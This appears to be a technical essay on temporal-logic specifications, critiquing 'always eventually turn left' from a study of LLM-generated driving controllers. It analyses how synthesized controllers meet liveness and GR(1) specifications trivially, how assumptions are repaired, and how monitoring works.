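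The trained controller's perfect score also depends on the model of the junction. The controller would turn left on green even if a car were coming from the left, which rule 9 forbids. But the model, as drawn, has no cars coming from the left, and its oncoming cars and pedestrians appear only while the left-turn light is not green. If an engineer added a driver who runs a red light from the left, the controller would break rule 9.

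### The two sample properties

Two sample properties follow the second module:

- G( action=turn_left -> (left_turn_light in {flashing, green}) )
- G( F action=turn_left )

The first is a safety property that allows a left turn only when the left-turn light is flashing or green. It is stricter than anything in the list of 15, since it forbids turning left on red even on an empty road. NuSMV cannot check it against the module as printed, because it refers to the variable left_turn_light, and the module declares only green_left_turn_light, a Boolean with no value for "flashing". Even with the declared variable substituted, the property could still fail, because the light could turn red during the one-step delay and the car would then turn left on red.

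The second is GF turn left, "always eventually turn left", the only formula in the supplement that requires the car to turn left. Whether the printed modules satisfy it depends on what the light and the traffic are allowed to do.

Neither property is among the 15 rules, so neither contributed to the scores, and Yang and colleagues report no verdict for either. They seem to have included them to show how to write a property in NuSMV, so it would be unfair to treat "always eventually turn left" as their considered view of a good left-turn requirement. It is the obvious first attempt, though, and other people writing specifications could easily make it too.

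### Later work from the same group

The figures of 60% and 90% are for a 2023 model, and the group has since used newer models and found other ways to use the model checker's results. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) also restrict their specifications to safety properties, as Alpern and Schneider define them. A typical rule, G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity), means that whenever the robot sees a pedestrian, it must not send a command to move at the next step. The X allows for the delay between seeing and acting. Even their rule against needless waiting is a safety property. If the robot is at a stop sign and there is no car or pedestrian, it must not be stopping at the next step, whereas rule 13 in the driving study allows any finite wait.

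In this approach, the language model writes short programs for a robot, and only programs that pass every rule become training examples. Training on 100 of these examples raised the probability of a compliant program by over 50 percent on driving tasks and by an average of 30 percent on other robots. The researchers report that the probability reached nearly 100 percent on the driving tasks. Putting one worked example in the prompt, without any training, did about as well on those tasks.

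Yang and colleagues also offer a theorem for building long plans out of short ones. If two plans each satisfy a safety property, and the step from one to the other never creates a violation, then the combined plan satisfies the property too. This holds for rules about one step or two neighbouring steps, including the rules in their experiments. It fails for some other safety properties because the proof leaves out the steps taken before the second plan. For example, two plans that each start with a stop, turn left once and end with a stop both satisfy "turn left at most once". The step between them adds no left turn, but the combined plan turns left twice.

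Researchers have also studied how likely a plan is to satisfy the rules. In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) separate uncertainty about what the robot sees from uncertainty about what it plans to do. They have the robot look again when it is uncertain what it sees, and they train the model on the cases where certainty is high. They report up to 40% less variability and an improvement of up to 5% in the probability of meeting the specifications.

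Training changes a model's internal weights, which takes computing power and is hard to inspect. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LAD-VF*, leave the weights alone and improve the prompt. One language model writes a plan, the model checker counts the violated rules, and a language model uses the result to suggest changes to the prompt. They compared this with the 2023 training method:

| Method | Driving tasks, test score | Outdoor robot | Indoor robot | Robot arm |
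|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ranked pairs (2023 method) | 0.978 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Improving the prompt | 0.860 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The scores are the average share of rules satisfied. The older method still scores higher on the driving test, but its score drops much more when the robot changes. The robot results come from 20 tasks per robot, with only two rules listed for the indoor robot and one for the arm. The paper is also unclear about how many rules were used for the 0.860 score. Its description of the experiment gives 15, but a later comparison lists the same score for three rules and 0.710 for ten.

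Yang and colleagues call their measure a "safety score". Their example of a safety specification, G(pedestrian → F stop), is rule 1 of the driving study and is a liveness property under the formal definitions.

All these methods require someone to write formulas. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce that work by training a small neural network on the model checker's verdicts, so that it can assess plans against rules in ordinary English. A language model first classifies a plan as obeying or breaking a rule, and the network estimates whether that classification is right. In one example, the language model classified a plan as breaking the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". The network estimated a 97.1% probability that the plan complied, and the model checker confirmed that it did. Accuracy was at least 95% on driving tasks and at least 90% on an indoor robot and a drone.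 Planners trained using these estimates complied 10 to 20 percent more often than planners trained by the comparison methods.

The network can be no better than the formulas behind its training labels, and one of the five driving formulas is doubtful. It stands for English rules such as "Do not remain stopped if the road is clear", and Yang and colleagues print it as

F ¬(pedestrian ∨ car ∨ red light) → X publish velocity.

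The formula has no brackets to show how much of it F covers. In the other four formulas, G is evidently meant to cover the whole "if … then" statement. If F does the same here, the statement only has to hold at some step, and it holds at any step with a red light because the "if" part is then false. A car that meets one red light could therefore stay where it is forever, even on a clear road, and the model checker would label its plan compliant.

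## How a controller satisfies "always eventually turn left" trivially

A controller satisfies a specification trivially when it meets the specification but defeats its purpose. For example, a car could stop at one red light, stay there for ever and still count as compliant. A controller can also satisfy "always eventually turn left" trivially. Yang and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from the definitions.

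GF turn left holds on a trace exactly when the trace contains infinitely many left turns, so changing the actions at finitely many steps cannot affect whether it holds. For example, replacing an hour of careful driving with an hour of collisions makes no difference to the formula's truth. F turn left is also a liveness property, but it can depend on a single step. If a trace contains only one left turn, replacing that turn with another action makes F turn left false.

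The formula also mentions nothing except the action. A car that turns left once every six steps, always on green and on a clear road, satisfies GF turn left. It would still satisfy the formula if it took the same actions with a red light and an oncoming car at every step. The formula doesn't mention the destination either. Yang and colleagues include a symbol named "goal" in the supplement's mathematical definition of a model, but it appears in none of the 15 rules and in neither sample property. Any controller that keeps issuing the action for ever therefore satisfies the formula, whatever the light, the traffic or the destination.

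A requirement of this form can be sensible in other settings. Alpern and Schneider give starvation freedom as an example of liveness, meaning that a process in a computer makes progress infinitely often. This requirement needs no further conditions because progress is useful whenever it comes. A left turn, however, is useful only at the right moment and on the right route, and infinitely many left turns satisfy GF turn left whether or not they are useful.

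### Controllers that only keep turning

Here are five controllers that observe nothing at all. The times assume ten steps a second.

| Controller | Left turns in the first million steps | Longest gap between turns |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left at every step | 1,000,000 | 1 step |
| Turn left once a minute | 1,666 | 600 steps |
| Turn left once every million steps | 1 | 1,000,000 steps (about 28 hours) |
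| Turn left at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | 20 | no limit |
| Turn left at random, with probability 0.001 at each step | about 1,000 | no limit |

A controller that turns left at every step needs no memory or sensors. A synthesis algorithm given only GF turn left as its specification could correctly return this controller.

The once-a-minute controller still passes if an engineer blames the word "eventually" and adds a deadline of 600 steps. Its fault is that it turns when the minute is up, even if a lorry is coming.

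With the million-step controller, a passenger could sit in the car for a whole day without seeing a left turn. The formula does not restrict what the car does in the meantime, so the car could be parked.

The doubling controller makes 20 turns in the first 28 hours. Its 30th turn comes after about 20 months and its 31st about 20 months after that. Alur and Henzinger give a milder example in *Finitary Fairness*, which studies schedulers, programs that decide which of several processes runs next. A schedule is fair if every process gets infinitely many turns, meaning that each process always eventually runs. In one fair schedule, process l runs once and then process r once, then l twice and r once, then l three times and r once, and so on, so the wait for r grows without limit. A car that turned left whenever r ran would make 1,412 left turns in the first million steps.

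Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009), in *Finitary Winning in ω-Regular Games*, describe a lift whose response time grows from request to request. The lift eventually answers every call, as required, but they consider it utterly unsatisfactory. They also explain why people still leave out the time limit. An unbounded "eventually" does not depend on how finely an engineer divides time into steps, and it can replace a complicated limit that varies from case to case. If an engineer speeds up a controller from ten steps a second to a hundred, a 30-step deadline shrinks from three seconds to 0.3, while GF turn left can stay as it is.

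The probability that the random controller makes no left turn in the next n steps is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37% for 1,000 steps and about 0.005% for 10,000, and approaches zero as n grows. The probability that the car never turns left again after a given step is therefore zero. A trace violates GF turn left only if such a step exists. Because there are countably many steps, and a countable union of events with probability zero also has probability zero, the controller satisfies the formula with probability 1.

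That is slightly weaker than satisfying it on every trace, because the controller could in principle stop at every step, though with probability zero. NuSMV does not handle probabilities, so an engineer would have to model the random choice as nondeterministic, and NuSMV would then return a trace with no further left turns as a counterexample.

The random controller's waits have no limit either. Alur and Henzinger note that a scheduler choosing between two processes at random is fair with probability 1, but the probability that its waits stay within any fixed bound is 0. The random car drives for 26 days on average before it first goes 10,000 steps (about 17 minutes) without a left turn. If it drives long enough, it will also go a year without one.

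### Why finite memory limits the wait

The doubling schedule cannot run forever on a real computer, because it needs unlimited memory and a controller on a real computer has only finitely many internal states.

If a controller has n internal states and every trace it can produce satisfies GF turn left, then it turns left at least once in any n consecutive steps.

The proof uses the same kind of loop that gave F turn left a deadline in the 50-state model. If the controller takes n steps without turning left, it passes through n + 1 states, counting the one it starts from, so it visits at least one state twice. If the environment keeps repeating the observations it supplied between those two visits, the controller can keep repeating its actions and never turn left again, which contradicts the assumption.

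If the environment is a model with m states, the limit becomes n × m steps. A four-state controller at a three-state traffic light would have to turn left at least once in any 12 steps. As with F turn left, a fairness assumption about the light can remove the limit.

Alur and Henzinger prove a result of this kind for schedulers, and *From Liveness to Promptness* applies the same reasoning to synthesized controllers.

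The million-step controller shows that the limit of n steps is exact. It goes 999,999 steps without a left turn, so it needs at least a million states. A counter from 1 to 1,000,000 has exactly that many and fits in 20 bits of memory. The doubling schedule eventually has a gap longer than any given n, so no finite number of states is enough. If an engineer programmed the doubling schedule with a 20-bit counter that returns to zero when full, the schedule would restart every 29 hours and the gaps would stop growing.

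A limit on the wait is of little use if it is enormous. A 64-bit counter has 2⁶⁴ states, so at ten steps a second, the proof guarantees only that the robot will turn left within about 58 billion years.

The argument does not carry over to every formula with "eventually". *From Liveness to Promptness* gives a counterexample for FG. Adapted to turns, it is a controller that turns left for any number of steps, possibly for ever. If it leaves this phase, it stops for one step and then turns left for ever. Every trace satisfies FG turn left, and the controller needs only three states, but there is no limit on how long it can take to reach the final phase. The proof fails because the loop in the first phase consists of left turns, so repeating it for ever satisfies the formula.

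### The difference between a command and a turn

In the supplement's code, GF turn left depends only on the value of the variable "action". The left-turn modules have no variable for the car's position, speed or direction, and the action does not affect their lights or traffic, so a left turn leaves the car where it was.

The study assumes that every command succeeds. Without that assumption, a car that cannot move can satisfy the formula as long as its computer keeps issuing the command to turn left.

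The length of a step also matters. Suppose a left turn at a junction takes four seconds, or 40 steps. The once-a-minute controller issues "turn left" for only one step, a tenth of a second, which would hardly move the steering wheel of a real car. The controller could satisfy GF turn left for years without ever completing a left turn.

According to *Timing Semantics for Abstraction and Execution of Synthesized High-Level Robot Control*, by Raman, Piterman and colleagues, most synthesis approaches make simplifying assumptions about how a robot physically carries out its actions, including when actions finish relative to one another and what can change around the robot in the meantime. For example, an oncoming car might appear halfway through a left turn.

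Even when every command succeeds, a car can satisfy the formula as well as any car could by turning left around the same block until it runs out of fuel. Conversely, a car can follow a left-bending road under the command "go straight" and end up facing left, but this does not count as a left turn under the formula.

### How such controllers score on the driving rules

The study by Yang and colleagues gives no scores for trivial controllers, but its 15 printed rules are enough to work out the scores by hand and see whether the rules would have caught these controllers. The table assumes that every traffic situation named in the rules can occur at any step.

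| Controller | Rules it fails | Score | GF turn left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 7, 10, 13 | 12 of 15 | fails |
| Always turn left | 1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 12 | 9 of 15 | holds |
| Stop and turn left alternately | 2, 9, 12 | 12 of 15 | holds |

A car that always stops breaks none of the safety rules. Eight of them forbid particular movements, and rule 6 allows any of the four actions. The car also satisfies rules 1, 4 and 8, which require it to eventually stop. It fails only the three rules that require it to eventually do something else.

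A car that always turns left fails rules 1, 4 and 8 because it never stops, and rules 2, 9 and 12 because it turns in front of other cars. It satisfies rules 7, 10 and 13 because it does something other than stop. It satisfies five more because they are about going straight or turning right, which it never does. This is vacuous satisfaction, where a formula holds although part of it makes no difference. The car also satisfies rule 6, for a total of nine.

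Like the car that always turns left, the alternating car ignores its surroundings. It turns left at every second step, even into oncoming traffic, and stops at the others. Because it stops again and again, it satisfies rules 1, 4 and 8 whatever happens on the road, and because it also moves again and again, it satisfies rules 7, 10 and 13. Adding the stops raises the score from 9 to 12, the same as for a car that never moves.

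A car that always stops satisfies 12 of the 15 rules, or 80%, while the language model's answers averaged 60% before training. The comparison is rough because the study's models of the road leave out some situations. In a model with no stop signs, for instance, rule 13 cannot fail, so the stationary car scores 13. Even with a score of 12, an answer that produced a stationary car would have been preferred to any answer that satisfied 11 rules or fewer. There is no evidence that this happened. The post-training left-turn controller printed in the study does move, and a stationary car could not get its reported score of 15 if a light ever turns green.

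### Stopping after a collision

A car can hit a pedestrian and still satisfy rule 1, G(pedestrian → F stop), even though it reads like a rule for protecting pedestrians. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing on the left at step 1. The car turns left, hits the pedestrian at step 3, drives on and stops at step 600, about a minute later. That stop satisfies the rule for this pedestrian and every other one the car has met by then. Rule 1 holds on the whole trace as long as the car stops again at some point after each later encounter.

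None of the study's propositions represents a collision, but adding such a proposition would not help if the rule remained a liveness property. A robot can still satisfy any liveness property after a collision if it then behaves in the right way, so no liveness property can forbid collisions.

The same reasoning applies to rule 4. A car can drive straight past a stop sign and still satisfy the rule by stopping later, at the next junction or in its garage.

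Rules 5 and 14 limit the danger to pedestrians when the car turns right or goes straight, but only rule 1 covers left turns. Rule 1 was probably meant to say "stop in time", and a human reader would take it that way. The group's 2024 rule for robots, which allows a delay of only one step, is much closer to that meaning.

### What the formula does exclude

GF turn left rules out any controller with at least one trace on which, after some point, the robot never turns left again.

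The formula also rules out most successful trips. The task in the study was "turn left at traffic light", which calls for one left turn. A car that makes the turn safely, drives home and parks permanently has done what the passenger wanted but still violates the formula.

Traces are infinite, so we need a convention for extending a run that ends. Alpern and Schneider repeat its final state forever. A finished run then satisfies GF turn left exactly when its last action is "turn left". A trip that ends with the car parked violates the formula, but a run satisfies it if the control program crashes during a left turn.

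### Reading it as one requirement among several

It may be fairer to judge the formula together with the light rule that Yang and colleagues print above it, which allows a left turn only on a flashing or green light. A car that always stops satisfies the light rule but violates GF turn left. The two sample properties for the right-turn controller have the same weakness as the light rule, since a stationary car satisfies both. One forbids turning right while a pedestrian is on the right, and the other forbids it while a car is coming from the left.

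Alpern and Schneider's decomposition theorem supports this reading because it pairs each liveness property with a safety property. An engineer who objects to GF turn left only because no finite run, however bad, can violate it would have to object to all liveness properties.

The light rule excludes the blind controllers. If the light can be red at any step, each of the four controllers with a fixed schedule breaks the rule on some trace by turning left on red, and the random controller can too.

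The light rule works less well against controllers that obey the light. One controller might let 999 green lights pass before each left turn. Another might circle the same block forever, always turning on green. If the light keeps turning green, both controllers satisfy the light rule and GF turn left. Further safety rules could stop them from turning in front of other cars, but none of the 15 rules forbids letting a green light pass or circling a block.

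The defence also depends on treating the requirements as a conjunction, so that a controller fails if it breaks any of them. The study instead ranks controllers by giving them one point for each rule they satisfy. If GF turn left had been a sixteenth rule, the car that always stops would have stayed at 12 points. The blind alternating car would have risen to 13 and ranked above it, despite turning into oncoming traffic.

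## Assumptions about the environment, and controllers that make them fail

A car that waits for a green light can fail "always eventually turn left", because its controller does not control the light and the light may never change. A controller that ignores its surroundings can still satisfy the specification. To check the careful controller fairly, an engineer has to state assumptions about what the light and the traffic will do. Some controllers can also satisfy the specification trivially, by preventing the environment from meeting those assumptions.

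### Running the two printed controllers

Yang and colleagues print two left-turn modules. The one from before training reacts to the left-turn light but also waits for a clear road, while the one from after training reacts only to the light. Whether they satisfy GF turn left depends on what the environment does.

| What the environment guarantees | Checks only the light | Also waits for a clear road |
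|---|---|---|
| nothing | fails | fails |
| the light is green infinitely often | holds | fails |
| the light is green infinitely often, and the road is clear infinitely often | holds | fails |
| the light is green and the road clear at the same step, infinitely often | holds | holds |

If the light stays red forever, neither car ever moves. If the light is green infinitely often, the module that checks only the light turns left after every green step, so it turns infinitely often. A car may block the other module each time. The third row does not rule this out, because the light could be green with a car coming at every odd step, and red with a clear road at every even step. A green light and a clear road would then each occur infinitely often, but never at the same step.

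A controller that blindly turns left at every step passes in all four rows, so it does best and the most careful controller does worst when GF turn left is the only criterion.

The result also depends on how the engineer models the light. If the light cycles through three colours in a fixed order, it turns green every third step, and the light-only module passes without any further assumption. If the engineer cautiously allows any colour to follow any other, the light can alternate between red and yellow forever, and both modules fail.

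### Fairness assumptions

GF green and GF(green ∧ clear) are fairness assumptions, meaning that the environment is assumed to do something infinitely often, but at no particular rate. An engineer can make the requirement conditional on either one. The light-only module satisfies GF green → GF turn left on every trace, and the more careful module satisfies GF(green ∧ clear) → GF turn left.

This means little unless the assumption is true of the actual junction. Where the signal holds back all conflicting traffic while the left-turn arrow is green, GF green is enough for both modules, because a green light implies a clear road. Where drivers have to find a gap in oncoming traffic, the engineer needs the stronger assumption and some reason to believe it.

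An assumption that is too strong makes the specification easy to satisfy and the controller useless. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives an example from hardware design. A component must eventually grant every request, but it must not grant anything in the step after a "cancel" signal or after another grant. If the cancel signal never stops, no component can meet both requirements.

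The assumption G ¬cancel solves the problem, but a component built on it would ignore the cancel signal. GF ¬cancel is weaker, but it restricts the environment even when there are no requests. G(request → F ¬cancel) is slightly too weak if the component must produce its output before reading its input, because the request may arrive at the only step without a cancel signal. G(request → X F ¬cancel) works, and so do infinitely many assumptions between these two.

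Chatterjee and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds assumptions. It first forbids as few environment moves as possible, then adds fairness conditions to some of the remaining moves. Under a fairness condition, if the environment can make a move infinitely often, it does so. Finding the smallest set of these conditions is NP-hard, so the algorithm instead finds a set from which it can't remove any condition. Chatterjee and colleagues also require that the environment be able to meet the assumption whatever the system does, a requirement that GF green can fail.

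### The GR(1) form and the parked car

GR(1) gives these implications a fixed form. In the version that Kress-Gazit and colleagues use for robots, the environment's assumptions and the robot's guarantees each have three parts. An initial part describes the first step, a safety part restricts changes from one step to the next, and a liveness part lists goals of the form GF p, where p contains no temporal operators. The form cannot express FG p, so a specification cannot directly require the robot to "eventually park for good".

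Here is a left-turn specification in this form. The signal turns green only when a detector in the road senses a waiting car. The car can stand on the detector or short of it, and a left turn takes it round the block and back to its position short of the detector. At each step, the light changes first and then the car responds. There is no other traffic.

| Part | Environment's assumptions | Car's guarantees |
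|---|---|---|
| Initial | The light is red. | The car stands short of the detector. |
| Safety | If the car is not on the detector, the light is red at the next step. | The car turns left only from the detector and only on green. |
| Liveness | GF green | GF turn left |

A controller that pulls onto the detector, waits for green, turns left and starts again satisfies the specification. A controller that pulls onto the detector and then ignores every green light violates it, because GF green can hold while the car never turns.

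But a car that parks forever short of the detector satisfies the specification. The light never turns green, so GF green is false and the implication is true. A synthesis tool could therefore correctly return the parked car, even though the specification rejects a car that ignores green lights.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues noted in 2009 that an environment might fail to reach its goals because the robot prevented it. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player.

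Synthesis tools do produce such controllers. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describe one produced by a tool called slugs. A robot and a moving obstacle, which is really another robot, share a maze with two rows of three cells. Because of walls on the left and right, they can change rows only in the middle column. The robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The assumption is that the obstacle keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners.

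The robot and the obstacle could easily take turns in the middle. But in the slugs strategy, the robot waits until the obstacle moves to the upper row, then enters the lower left corner and stays there forever. The obstacle can no longer reach that corner, so the assumption about the obstacle fails and the robot no longer has to visit anything. If the obstacle does not move at the start, the robot blocks the middle column instead.

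### What the strict semantics prevents

Under a plain implication, the car could also turn left on red once and then park short of the detector forever. Because GF green is false on the whole trace, the implication would hold despite the turn on red.

GR(1) synthesis usually rules this out with a stricter reading, in which, as Bloem and colleagues explain, the system must keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. When the car turns on red, the light has not yet broken any safety assumption, so the car fails at that step, whatever happens later.

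The stricter reading does not rule out the car that only parks, because parking breaks no safety guarantee. Bloem and colleagues show the same gap with a system that grants requests. The environment is assumed to make infinitely many requests, but it must not repeat a request before receiving a grant. A system that never grants anything therefore stops the requests and makes the assumption fail. If the system must grant each request at the next step, it violates the specification under the stricter reading at the first missed grant. If it must only grant each request eventually, no single step breaks the guarantee, so the stricter reading still accepts the system.

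The parked car would fail a deadline in the same way. "Turn left at least once in every 30 steps" is a safety guarantee, and the parked car violates it at step 30. But no careful car can meet this guarantee unless the light also has a deadline, such as turning green within 20 steps whenever a car waits on the detector.

### Repairing the assumption

The trouble with GF green is that it holds the light responsible for something the car can prevent. One way to repair it is to assume

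GF(green ∨ car not on the detector).

A car parked short of the detector now makes the assumption true by its own position, so it must turn left infinitely often, and it fails because it never does. The sensible controller still passes. While its car waits on the detector, only a green light can make the condition true, so the light must eventually turn green if the assumption holds.

The new assumption also passes Chatterjee and colleagues' test, since the light can meet it whatever the car does, by turning green whenever a car has been waiting. D'Ippolito and colleagues recommend the same condition, which they call "assumption compatibility". If it holds, no synthesized controller can prevent the environment from meeting its assumptions. An engineer can check it by running synthesis with the roles swapped, so that the environment has to meet the assumptions whatever the system does.

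Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong. In the maze, for example, the obstacle cannot guarantee its visits if the robot blocks its way, so the assumption does not meet the condition, even though the two robots could easily share the maze.

### Remedies in the synthesis method

Bloem and colleagues list four goals for a synthesized system. It should meet its guarantees when the assumptions hold, do as well as it can when they fail, keep trying when it cannot force success, and help the environment meet the assumptions. Ordinary synthesis achieves only the first. For example, a flight control system might assume that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 101 arrive, the system can satisfy the implication without serving any of them.

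They compare several ways to do better, including these.

| Approach | What it offers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Error-resilient synthesis | The system meets its guarantees despite up to k violations of safety assumptions between sufficiently long periods without any. | It does not cover failures of liveness assumptions such as GF green. |
| Robust synthesis | Small violations of the assumptions cause only small violations of the guarantees. | Someone has to define how large a violation is, and the method prepares only for the worst case. |
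| Best-effort strategies | Where the system cannot force success, it uses a strategy that no other strategy improves on in every respect. | The efficient method works only for certain kinds of goals. |
| Assume-guarantee synthesis | It constructs both sides, and each side works with any replacement for the other that meets its own specification. | There may be no solution even when the two sides could cooperate. |
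| Rational synthesis | It constructs the system together with strategies that the other components have no reason to abandon. | The guarantee may fail if a component behaves differently anyway. |

The last two approaches address the parked car most directly, but they treat the environment as something to design or advise, and someone who builds a car's controller usually has to accept the traffic light as it is. Bloem and colleagues concluded that none of the approaches they compared met all four goals.

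#### Non-conflicting synthesis

Majumdar and colleagues leave the assumptions as they are and place an extra condition on the controller. A controller is non-conflicting if, after every finite run it can produce, the environment can still continue in a way that meets its liveness assumptions. Let C be the set of traces that the controller can produce and A the set of traces that satisfy those assumptions. The condition is then

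Prefixes(C) = Prefixes(C ∩ A).

This resembles the definition of a liveness property, except that this controller must be able to produce the continuation. A controller that parks the car short of the detector forever is conflicting, because it cannot produce any continuation that satisfies GF green.

No LTL formula can express this condition, because it concerns all of a controller's traces together. Suppose one controller waits short of the detector until the road ahead is clear and then pulls forward. Another never pulls forward. If the road never clears, both produce the same trace, with a stationary car and a red light. Only the second controller prevents the light from ever turning green, but the trace does not show this.

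Majumdar and colleagues therefore change the synthesis algorithm. The usual algorithm computes the states from which the robot can win, whether by reaching its own goal or merely by keeping the environment from reaching one. The new algorithm adds another level of iteration, which accepts a state only if the robot's goal is still reachable from it. On the maze, it produces the strategy in which the robot and the obstacle take turns.

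The result is guaranteed to be non-conflicting if every trace that satisfies the robot's goals also satisfies the environment's. The left-turn example meets this condition, since a car that turns left only on green cannot turn infinitely often without infinitely many green lights. Where the condition fails, the engineer can add the environment's goals to the robot's. This makes the problem somewhat larger, but the worst-case time still grows with the square of the number of states, as it does for ordinary GR(1) synthesis. (Kress-Gazit and colleagues had given a cubic bound in 2009.)

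A non-conflicting controller can still be a poor one. Suppose the car rolls onto the detector once every million steps, turns left if the light is green at the next step, and otherwise backs off. The light can always turn green on a later visit, and the car turns left whenever it does, so the controller is non-conflicting and satisfies GF green → GF turn left. The controller would fail with the repaired assumption, because the light could stay red during each brief visit and meet that assumption while the car was away.

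#### Repair while the robot is running

More recent work deals with assumptions that turn out to be false during operation. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, use a monitor that checks the safety assumptions at every step. In their example, a robot plans to drive from an assembly area to a loading area through an aisle. It assumes that an obstacle in a nearby walkway will stay there, but the obstacle moves into the aisle.

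An earlier method would ask the user to add the assumption that the obstacle repeatedly leaves the aisle, and the robot would then wait for it to leave. Meng and Kress-Gazit instead relax the false assumption and look for a new skill that makes the task possible again. Here the new skill is driving through the walkway, and the method synthesizes a controller that uses it.

Searching for new skills takes too long when there are many states. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose the skills and formal methods to check whether the specification is realizable with them. If a proposal fails, the language model receives a description of the problem and tries again. The paper demonstrates this on 12 violations in various workspaces.

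Both methods respond only to violations of safety assumptions, so they would not detect the problem with the parked car. A light that stays red violates no safety assumption, and no finite run can show that it will never turn green.

### A Lego forklift

In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) tested synthesized controllers on a real robot. The forklift had to carry cargo between stations without hitting obstacles. It had a station sensor, two distance sensors and an emergency button. Maoz and Ringert wrote one specification for a controller that pauses for two seconds after each command and another for a controller that runs continuously, with a cycle of about 50 milliseconds. Each synthesis took about two seconds, and the resulting controllers had 3,412 and 2,888 states.

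The main goal was to keep delivering cargo:

GF(drop cargo ∨ emergency off ∨ low obstacle).

"Emergency off" means somebody is pressing the emergency button, and "low obstacle" means the cargo sensor detects something away from a station. Maoz and Ringert explain that the forklift does not have to deliver if either event happens infinitely often.

If at least one of several events happens at infinitely many steps, then one of those events happens infinitely often. So the formula means that if emergencies and low obstacles eventually stop for good, the forklift must drop cargo infinitely often. In effect, the goal contains an assumption of the form FG, which GR(1) does not allow among its assumptions.

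The exceptions are reasonable, since the forklift has to stop in an emergency, but they also allow it to never deliver anything. This can happen if somebody presses the button once an hour forever, or if the forklift stops forever in front of a low obstacle that never moves. The specification assumes at most two low obstacles between stations, but this doesn't rule out the second case, because an obstacle that stays in view counts only once. Similarly, GF(turn left ∨ road not clear) allows a careful driver to wait in heavy traffic, but it also allows a car to never turn left at a junction where one pedestrian crosses each day.

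#### The forklift that stopped for ever

With an early version of the specification, the forklift sometimes stopped and did not move again. Two assumptions were responsible. One was that the station sensor's reading does not change while the forklift is stopped. The other was that if the forklift goes forward, it eventually leaves the station.

The controller drove the forklift forward at a station and, if it was still there at the next step, stopped it forever. The sensor reading then could not change, so the forklift could never leave the station, which violated the second assumption. Because that assumption failed, the controller no longer had to deliver cargo, just as the parked car no longer has to turn left.

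Maoz and Ringert found the cause because their tool labels each controller transition with its reason, and one possible reason is to prevent the environment from reaching a goal. This controller had only 80 states, but later ones were too large to inspect by hand. Maoz and Ringert suggested that Klein and Pnueli's test for "well-separated" environments might find such problems automatically.

The corrected assumption adds exceptions for when the forklift stops or backs up, the same kind of repair as "or the car is not on the detector". The final assumptions about reaching a station make no exception for turning, although a real forklift that keeps driving in circles may never reach one. But if turning were also an exception, the environment could satisfy these assumptions by presenting obstacles, even if the forklift never reached a station, because a forklift that faces an obstacle can only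 stop, back up or turn.

The environment can also exploit gaps in the assumptions. In the continuous version, the lift motor sends a signal when it has finished, and the specification at first allowed this signal only while the controller was waiting for it. The controller stopped waiting one step after the signal, which left time for a second one. The specification treated the cargo as loaded after the first signal and unloaded after the second, so no controller could satisfy it. To find this problem, Maoz and Ringert had to work through an environment strategy with 3,735 states. They then ruled out two signals in a row.

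#### False assumptions on the real robot

Other assumptions failed even though the controller did nothing to make them fail. An early one was that turning clears the distance sensor at the next step. But in a corner of the room, the forklift turned, faced another wall and stopped. Maoz and Ringert then tried the weaker assumption that turning eventually clears the sensor. The forklift turned once and waited for the obstacle to disappear, because the assumption implied that it would.

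Sensor errors caused more serious trouble in the continuous version. Once, the station sensor wrongly detected a station, and the forklift stopped to drop its cargo. The next reading showed no station, which violated the assumption that the reading stays the same while the forklift is stopped. The forklift then went into an endless loop of stopping.

On another occasion, an obstacle was at the limit of the distance sensor's range, so the reading kept switching between "obstacle" and "no obstacle". This violated the assumption of at most two low obstacles between stations, and the forklift kept driving forward and no longer stopped for obstacles. Non-conflicting synthesis only prevents the controller from making the assumptions fail, so it is not designed for failures caused by sensors. For these, Maoz and Ringert point to error-resilient synthesis, which can tolerate a limited number of violated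 safety assumptions.

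## What finite runs can show about "eventually"

Maoz and Ringert watched their forklift stop and not move again. However long they had waited, the run would not have violated "always eventually drop cargo", because the forklift could still have started moving again later. Testing a robot, unlike proving something about its controller, always has this problem because every test is a finite run.

By definition, no finite run can refute liveness properties, but a finite run can confirm some of them. The first left turn confirms F turn left, whatever the car does afterward. No finite run can confirm GF turn left, because a car that has turned left a million times can still park and never turn again.

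### Three verdicts instead of two

A monitor is a program that runs alongside a system and checks a formula against the steps taken so far. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give such monitors three possible verdicts. For a finite run u and a formula φ, the verdict is

- true, if uσ ⊨ φ for every continuation σ ∈ Σ^ω;
- false, if uσ ⊨ φ for no continuation σ ∈ Σ^ω;
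- undecided, if some continuations satisfy φ and others violate it.

| Run so far | Never turn left on red | F turn left | GF turn left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 stops | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 100 stops, then a left turn on green | undecided | true | undecided |
| 100 stops, then a left turn on red | false | true | undecided |
| a million left turns on green | undecided | true | undecided |

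A finite run can only disprove "never turn left on red" and can only prove F turn left. It can prove or disprove "turn left within 30 steps", which is always settled by step 30, but it can never settle GF turn left.

A verdict of true or false never changes later, because it already covers every continuation of the run. In his lecture slides, Leucker (2013) calls this property impartiality and notes that no logic with only two truth values can have it on unfinished runs. After 100 stops without a left turn, such a logic must assign either true or false to F turn left. False would be wrong if the car turned left at step 101, and true would be wrong if it never turned left.

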